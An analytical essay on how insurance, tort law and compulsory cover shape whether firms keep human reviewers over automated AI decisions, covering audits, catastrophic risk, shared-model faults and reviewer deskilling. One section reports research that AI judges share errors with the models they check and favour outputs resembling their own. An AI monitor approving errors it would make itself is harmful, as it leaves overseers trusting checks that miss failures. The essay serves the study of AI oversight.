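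That assumption is more plausible for some kinds of work than others. A reviewer who wrongly holds up a $10,000 payment might cost the company a $100 late fee, but catching a duplicate payment of that size to a failing supplier saves the full $10,000. The reviewer could wrongly stop 99 payments for every duplicate caught and still save the company money. The late fees would probably be too small for an insurance claim, so the reviewer would look even better in the insurer's records. With tax returns, a reviewer's mistake can cost a client as much as the software's, so the number of wrongful changes matters much more.

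The claims now accumulating will not settle this question soon. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, and more than twice as many as in 2024. But McMullin says most have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. A suit over the text used to train a model does not help an insurer decide whether to require a reviewer's approval for payments.

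Insurers that require human review from every customer will have no claims data on work done without it. If they let customers choose, companies will probably remove reviewers from their easiest tasks first, so unsupervised AI will look safer than it is. An insurer would get a fairer comparison by studying companies that dropped review of the same task at different times. It could count claims before and after each change and compare them with claims over the same period at companies that kept their reviewers.

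The insurer would also need to know about the losses that reviewers prevented, which don't appear in claims files. AIUC proposes that financial institutions record near misses as well as incidents. For each one, they would identify the control that prevented or limited the loss, and say whether the failure came from the model, the data, the settings or human oversight. An insurer could use these records to estimate how many errors a reviewer catches and how many the reviewer adds.

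The clearest sign of a reversal would be a lower published rate for the same task without human approval. Insurers selling ordinary business policies generally have to file their rates with state regulators, so such a discount could appear in public records. However, Cowbell's new policy is non-admitted, and much of the early AI cover may be too. For these policies, the evidence would have to come from quotes to the same company with and without a reviewer, or from policy terms that limit when staff can overrule the software.

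### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think governments could usefully leave some regulation to insurers, because insurers have their own money at stake. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), they argue that insurers can reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, by choosing whom to cover, charging more for greater risks and advising customers on preventing losses. If governments did this for AI, insurers would work out which tasks need a human reviewer and change their requirements faster than a legislature as the evidence changed.

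Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this account exaggerates how much insurers do to make their customers safer. The market for AI insurance so far gives their view some support. An insurer that adds the CG 40 47 exclusion to a policy avoids covering the loss without making the AI any safer, and Testudo planned to win customers partly by not auditing them.

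Cost is one obstacle. An insurer that collects $5,000 a year from a small business cannot spend $10,000 testing that business's reviewers, though it might do so for a company that pays $500,000. If an insurer learns which kinds of review work and lowers its prices accordingly, competitors can copy the prices without paying for the research. Automated monitoring such as Harbor's may eventually make inspection cheap enough for small businesses, but it would inspect the AI agents more easily than the human reviewers.

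An insurer also has little reason to prevent harm that it does not pay for. Since few patients would sue over a PxDx refusal, Cigna's liability insurer would have had little reason to demand a careful review. An insurer's interest is closer to the public's when an injured person is likely to sue.

AIUC's standard is better evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, since a company that wants the certificate must let someone attack its agent and must fix any failures. Insurers could also ask for the measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend: training reviewers to recognize fatigue, rotating them before their attention fades, and giving them work that preserves their skills. An underwriter could check a staffing roster for these measures at little cost. The roster would show that the company had given its reviewers a fair chance to catch errors, but not that they caught more.

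### Why insurance money needs an audit

Bauer considers a related problem for clients of professional firms. If an accountant or translator uses AI that writes as well as an expert, the client cannot tell from the finished work whether anyone at the firm could catch a serious error. The firm can promise to pay if an AI error gets past its staff and the client can prove it. This promise costs less for a firm with capable staff than for one that only pretends to have them, because the capable firm will have to pay less often. If the promised payment is large enough for the job, a firm that is pretending will not offer it, so the client can tell which firms have capable staff.

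A guarantee is believable only up to the amount the firm can pay. Insurance raises that amount, but an insurer that never inspects the firms it covers charges capable firms and pretenders the same premium. Suppose a firm has $1.2 million of its own and passes 90% of its guarantee to such an insurer. It can now promise $12 million, if the insurer can pay the rest. But the firm's own share is still $1.2 million, and only that share costs a pretender more than a capable firm. The guarantee therefore distinguishes the two no better than it did without insurance.

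In Bauer's model, the widest range of jobs over which one guarantee can separate the two kinds of firm is proportional to

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*.

*W* is the firm's own money, *K* is the money the insurer puts behind the guarantee, *q* is the probability that an audit reveals whether the firm's people can catch errors, and *λ* is the insurer's markup over expected claims. Without an audit, *q* is zero, so *K* disappears from the formula. With an audit, the insurer charges a firm that only pretends its people can catch errors for its extra losses plus the markup, so the markup makes the guarantee more informative.

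Bauer's scenario sets *W* at 1.2, *K* at 1.8 and *λ* at 0.25. If the unit is a million dollars, the formula gives these values, with a second column for an insurer that puts up twice as much:

| Chance that an audit reveals the firm's ability | Insurer puts up $1.8 million | Insurer puts up $3.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.20 million | $1.20 million |
| 45% | $2.21 million | $3.23 million |
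| 100% | $3.45 million | $5.70 million |

In the first row, doubling the insurer's money does not widen the range of jobs over which the guarantee separates capable firms from pretenders. In the last row, it widens that range by about 65%. Without an audit, extra money can still move the range toward larger jobs without widening it, particularly if the insurer prices the whole profession as one class, because the guarantee then costs every firm more and is worthwhile only when more is at stake.

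The model also implies a testable prediction about the ISO exclusions. Where insurers used to inspect human review, withdrawing their cover should narrow the range of jobs in which a guarantee is informative. Where they never inspected it, withdrawal should mainly reduce the largest job size a guarantee can support.

These values are also assumptions in a theoretical model. Bauer's compliance firm could benefit if insurers demanded more audits. The mathematics shows that a guarantee can separate the firms under these conditions, but under some of them every firm might decide not to offer one. An audit could also make the guarantee unnecessary, because clients may learn the audit result from a tender document or a broker's rating.

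Better AI creates a further problem that audits do not solve. As firms without skilled reviewers become able to recover from errors nearly as well as firms with them, the guarantee becomes less useful for telling them apart, but it still costs money to administer. In Bauer's model, the smallest job that justifies a guarantee then grows without limit, whatever the insurer does. Firms doing ordinary work would lose this way of earning a return on their reviewers' skill, even if those reviewers could still catch a few errors that nobody else would.

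## Rare catastrophic failures: the losses that premiums leave out

Even an insurer that audits a firm's reviewers pays only up to the policy limit. If a reviewer might prevent a loss far above that limit, most of the benefit goes to people who have no influence on the premium, and their interests can differ greatly from the insurer's.

Suppose a firm makes 100,000 automated decisions a year with a system that errs 2% of the time. Its reviewers perform like the one in the break-even example, so they add a net 380 small errors a year. At $500 each, these errors cost $190,000 a year, and the reviewers are paid another $500,000. But the system also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that would cost $2 billion, and the reviewers halve that chance. This reduces the expected loss from $2 million a year to $1 million, so society gains $310,000 a year from review after subtracting the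 cost of the errors and pay.

The firm's insurer pays for every small error, and up to $50 million for a catastrophe. The firm would also lose $100 million of its own money. If the premium moves with the insurer's expected payments, keeping review has these effects each year:

| | Society | Insurer | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | −$500,000 | none | −$500,000 |
| Extra small errors | −$190,000 | −$190,000 | −$190,000, through the premium |
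| Smaller chance of catastrophe | +$1,000,000 | +$25,000 | +$75,000, of which $25,000 through the premium |
| Total | +$310,000 | −$165,000 | −$615,000 |

Dropping the reviewers would save the firm $500,000 a year in pay and $165,000 in premium, but add $50,000 in expected losses that it would bear itself, for a net gain of $615,000 a year.

A court applying the Hand formula would find the firm negligent for going without review, because review costs $690,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm. But the court would rule after the catastrophe, and the firm and its insurer could pay only $150 million of the $2 billion in harm.

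### When the answer changes

Raising the policy limit brings the firm's interest closer to society's. In the table below, the firm still has $100 million of its own. The last column gives the share of catastrophes that reviewers would have to prevent before the firm gained by keeping human review.

| Policy limit | Effect of review on insurer's payments | Effect of review on firm | Catch rate the firm needs |
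|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | +$165,000 | −$615,000 | No rate is enough |
| $500 million | −$60,000 | −$390,000 | No rate is enough |
| $1 billion | −$310,000 | −$140,000 | 63% |
| $1.9 billion | −$760,000 | +$310,000 | 34.5% |

The insurer prefers review once the limit reaches $380 million, but the firm prefers it only once the limit reaches $1.28 billion. Between those limits, the insurer's discount for keeping reviewers would be less than their pay, much like the discount for a copilot on the surgeon's jet.

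Review is worth its cost to society only if it prevents more than 34.5% of catastrophes. With a $50 million limit, though, the firm would drop even reviewers who prevented every catastrophe, because they would reduce the loss to the firm and its insurer by only $150,000 a year.

The AI policies now on sale have limits closer to $10 million or $25 million. If a generative AI exclusion removed all cover, the firm would pay for the small errors itself and gain $640,000 by dropping human review.

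### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. A firm with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 in liability exactly like one with $30,000. It may take on activities that are too dangerous, and once it has started, it spends too little on safety. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

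Such a firm also has little reason to buy enough insurance. If the firm with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 loss, 70% of its premium would go toward damages it would never pay if uninsured. In the invented example, the firm loses all $100 million in a catastrophe whether its policy limit is $50 million or $1.9 billion. The higher limit would add $925,000 a year to its premium, even if the firm kept human review, and would benefit only the victims.

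Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it is still liable for accidents it causes, so care helps only by making them less likely. If courts treated review as proper care in the invented example, review would save the firm and its insurer $150,000 a year on the catastrophe instead of $75,000, which is still far less than the $690,000 it costs.

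### How little a clean record proves

An insurer also has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that may never have happened. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one.

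Pooling many firms shortens the wait, since 100 similar firms provide 3,000 firm-years in three decades, but that is still too few to measure the value of review. In 3,000 firm-years, the insurer would expect three catastrophes without reviewers and one or two with them, a difference that chance could easily reverse. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers halve the risk, it would need roughly 46,000 firm-years with reviewers and another 46,000 without. As with robotaxis, a strict count would also start again with every software update.

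This uncertainty can lead an insurer to favor review for a while. Suppose the insurer cautiously puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 3/*n*. With a $50 million limit, it would value the reviewers' protection at $75 million divided by *n*. That exceeds the $190,000 cost of their small errors until *n* reaches about 395 firm-years, which forty firms would accumulate within ten years. Even if the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per firm per year, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them would have had a catastrophe by then. If none did, the insurer would start charging more for review, although the danger had not changed. Counting the full $2 billion loss and the reviewers' pay, review would remain worthwhile under the same cautious estimate for about 4,300 firm-years.

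### One fault at many firms

Pooling assumes that the firms fail independently. Suppose an insurer covers 200 firms like this one, all without reviewers, with a limit of $50 million each. It expects to pay $10 million a year for catastrophes. If the failures are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is less than 2%, and an insurer with $500 million of capital can probably pay for them.

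If all 200 firms use the same AI model, a single fault could make them all fail at once. The insurer's expected claims would still be $10 million a year, but they would come as one $10 billion bill about once in 1,000 years. An insurer with $500 million would pay what it had and collapse. Like Shavell's utility, it could not pay the full bill, so its own expected loss would be only $500,000 a year. Mortgage lenders' promises to buy back bad loans failed in a similar way when house prices fell nationwide.

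A shared fault also makes the insurer's records less informative. Ten years without a catastrophe at 200 firms provides 2,000 firm-years of evidence if their risks are independent, but only ten years' worth if one fault would strike them all. An insurer that recognizes this could cap its total payments for a single fault, buy reinsurance, or exclude the risk.

Human reviewers could limit such a failure if they worked independently. If each firm's reviewers had a 50% chance of stopping it, the fault would get through at about 100 firms instead of all 200. The first reviewer to notice it could also warn the other 199 firms, but the reviewer's own firm would not get a lower premium for the losses those firms avoided.

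### Would a reviewer notice?

The reviewers' 50% catch rate is an assumption, and there are good reasons to expect a lower one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also watch for failures, but people struggle to stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. And if an organization uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, an operator can hardly check each decision as it is made.

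People also become worse at finding things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, using cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the invented example, the catastrophic failure occurs about once in 100 million decisions, so most reviewers would never see one in their careers.

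A catastrophic failure might be easier to spot than a hidden object in an X-ray, especially if it produced thousands of strange outputs. But noticing a failure does not ensure the right response. Knight Capital's staff saw a large position building up, and the crew of Air France 447 had a stall warning, yet neither took the right action in time.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Reviewers might also lose the skills they need. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

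Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced this AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

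Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and a drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Even with AI, the rate in the later period was 25.3%, although the difference from the original 28.4% was not statistically significant.

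The study does not prove that the AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. A faster pace or different patients could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths. The largest drop, 12.1 points, was at the center with the highest rate beforehand, and part of it may have been a return to that center's usual level. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

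*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
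|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. The trial tested unaided performance after doctors had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the difference.

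The Polish study is closer to the situation of a human reviewer, who has to catch a failure while working with the AI every day. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

Neither colonoscopy study tested rare failures, since doctors found growths in more than a fifth of examinations. But if the invented firm's reviewers lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, their catch rate would fall from 50% to about 39%. Society's gain from review would then fall from $310,000 a year to about $100,000.

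### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI model doesn't get bored and costs much less than a team of people. If it cost $20,000 a year and added as many small errors as the human reviewers, it would have to prevent more than 10.5% of catastrophes to be worth using. But it might make the same mistakes as the first model.

Measuring whether two models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions requires allowing for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance, giving a score of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by also considering whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how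 confident they are.

They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, AI judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and one of Meta's Llama models 67%, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test. Such a judge would tend to approve errors it would make itself.

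*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

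More recent models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two such models each err 8% of the time, the second will miss about 62% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By the paper's formula, the three judges together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

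Replacing a language model with another kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for grading made many of the same errors.

#### Are the questions just hard?

Two independent models might fail on the same questions simply because those questions are harder. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analyzed the same kind of data with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

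This does not settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the statistics will classify the questions it affects as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, but adding models from other developers revealed their similarity. The researchers could not tell whether the models' errors were independent or whether the whole group was too similar for the dependence to show.

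If two models fail on the same cases, the second won't catch the first one's errors, whatever the reason they fail. The reason matters more when a firm is choosing between a second model and a person, because if the models fail on cases that are hard, a person may find them hard too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This is less useful as evidence of shared flaws, because two excellent forecasters would also appear to make the same large error if each gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened.

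Choosing less similar models helps somewhat. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models and smaller open-weight models shared few errors. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best frontier models did better alone, at 93.3%, because the small models were often wrong. A firm might get more from a weaker but different model by using it only to flag disagreements for a person to review. That would cost less than having people check every decision, but nobody would review an error that both models made.

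### Punitive damages for harm that nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in events so large that compensation would be impossible. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Once a company is certain to go bankrupt, it has no financial reason to avoid even greater harm.

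Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing a case about a smaller, related accident would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked. In the invented example, the firm and its insurer could not pay $1.85 billion of the $2 billion loss. At a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the unpaid part has an expected cost of $1.85 million a year. If the same weakness causes a smaller accident about once every 20 years, punitive damages of $37 million per accident would make the firm pay that amount on average. If reviewers halved the chance of both events, they would save the firm and its insurer a total of $1 million a year, and the firm would keep the reviewers.

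The method works only if warning accidents are common enough. If they happened less than about once every 54 years, the damages would have to exceed the firm's $100 million. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened. If it estimated 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the damages would fall to $3.7 million and the firm would drop its reviewers again.

A firm could also learn to prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, it could add a filter that stops familiar small accidents, avoid punitive damages, and dismiss its reviewers. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this is a danger and proposed higher damages for the kinds of accident that a company could prevent only by also making a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible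 in principle, but courts would need to know how the two risks are connected. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asks safety researchers to help estimate that connection.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would probably have to change too. When Weil presented the framework at Harvard in February 2026, it also included strict liability and a requirement to buy more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College (2026).

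### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A law could require firms to buy enough insurance for a catastrophe. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe how careful they are, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

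Compulsory insurance can weaken an organization's incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe that care. The 1986 article describes a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, worse training doesn't raise the premium, and the policy protects the utility from the consequences. Likewise, if the invented firm had to buy a $1.9 billion policy, it would keep its reviewers only if the insurer checked that they could do the job.

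A high requirement can also exclude small firms that cannot afford the premium, even if their work is worth the risk. An insurer whose largest AI policy covers $25 million is unlikely to sell one that covers $1.9 billion.

The insurance rules for nuclear power offer a way around that last problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together would provide about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would decide how to pay for anything above it.

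Suppose the 200 invented firms had a similar pool, with each paying $10 million after a $2 billion catastrophe at any of them. Without review, each firm would expect to pay $2 million a year into the pool. If all of them kept reviewers, each would expect to pay $1 million a year and would gain $310,000 after the costs of review, the same as society's gain per firm. Any single firm could still profit by dropping its reviewers, because the other 199 would pay almost all of the extra cost. The members would therefore have reason to inspect one another and to exclude firms whose reviewers signed forms without checking the decisions.

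The pool works only if most members can still pay. An accident at one nuclear plant leaves the others able to contribute, but a fault in a shared AI model could cause $2 billion of harm at each of the 200 firms on the same day. The pool would then hold $2 billion to cover $400 billion of losses. A government could promise to cover the rest, but a free guarantee would again relieve the firms of the cost. The government could instead charge each firm a fee based on which model it used and how well its reviewers performed in tests.

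Nuclear operators must also follow detailed safety rules and employ licensed reactor operators, so insurance is not the only reason they keep trained people in the control room. Shavell includes direct safety regulation among the remedies for firms that cannot pay, but how well regulation works depends on how well the regulator can identify the right precautions.

### Paid practice for fallback staff

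Somebody has to pay for the practice people need to take over in a rare failure. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators would get the least experience on the job.

Switching the AI off occasionally may not be enough to maintain people's skills. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection rate was still lower than before. Practice may work better if it includes rare cases and tells people what they missed. Airport screening systems do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A company could insert serious errors into the decisions its reviewers check, as long as it removed them before they took effect.

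Suppose such training cost the invented firm $100,000 a year and restored its reviewers' catch rate from 39% to 50%. The training would reduce society's expected loss by about $211,000, but the firm and its insurer would save only about $16,000 of that. In Bauer's model, too, a firm gains less from maintaining its staff's skills when it passes more of its liability to an insurer. Audits reduce this effect but do not remove it. The firm would therefore need a legal duty to provide the training, or a customer willing to pay for it.

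Training also prepares people mainly for failures that someone has already imagined because, as Bainbridge noted, a simulator cannot reproduce an unknown fault. Training can still give staff practice in stopping a system before they understand what is wrong, as long as their employer doesn't punish them for false alarms. A false alarm that stopped the invented firm's system for an hour might cost $20,000. If stopping in time would prevent the $2 billion loss, society would break even at 100,000 false alarms for each catastrophe prevented, but the firm and its insurer, with $150 million at stake between them, would break even at 7,500.
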